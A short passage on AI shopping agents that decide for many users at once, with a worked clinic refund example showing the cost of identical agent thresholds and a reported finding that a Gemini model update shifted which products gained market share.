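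Nobody has shown the same effect for waiting times, but an example suggests why it could matter. Suppose a clinic needs 100 of its 1,000 customers to accept an hour's delay, and the smallest refund each would accept ranges evenly from €5 to €25. If customers decide for themselves, a refund of €7 will attract about 100 people, who value the hour at €6 on average. If they all use the same agent, which accepts only refunds of at least €11.09, an offer of €11 attracts nobody and an offer of €12 attracts everyone. If the clinic then picks 100 customers at random, they will value the hour at €15 on average, so they will lose €3 each on average. The clinic also pays €1,200 in refunds instead of €700.

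An update to a model could change the decisions it makes for all its users at once. Allouah and colleagues found that market shares in their shop shifted substantially when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, even though the products were the same. The preview had favored products in the bottom row, while the official release favored the top row. An update could also raise or lower the price that a model puts on an hour of a user's time, and users might not notice. Those who had given their agents a minimum refund would have some protection if the new version followed that instruction as well as the old one.
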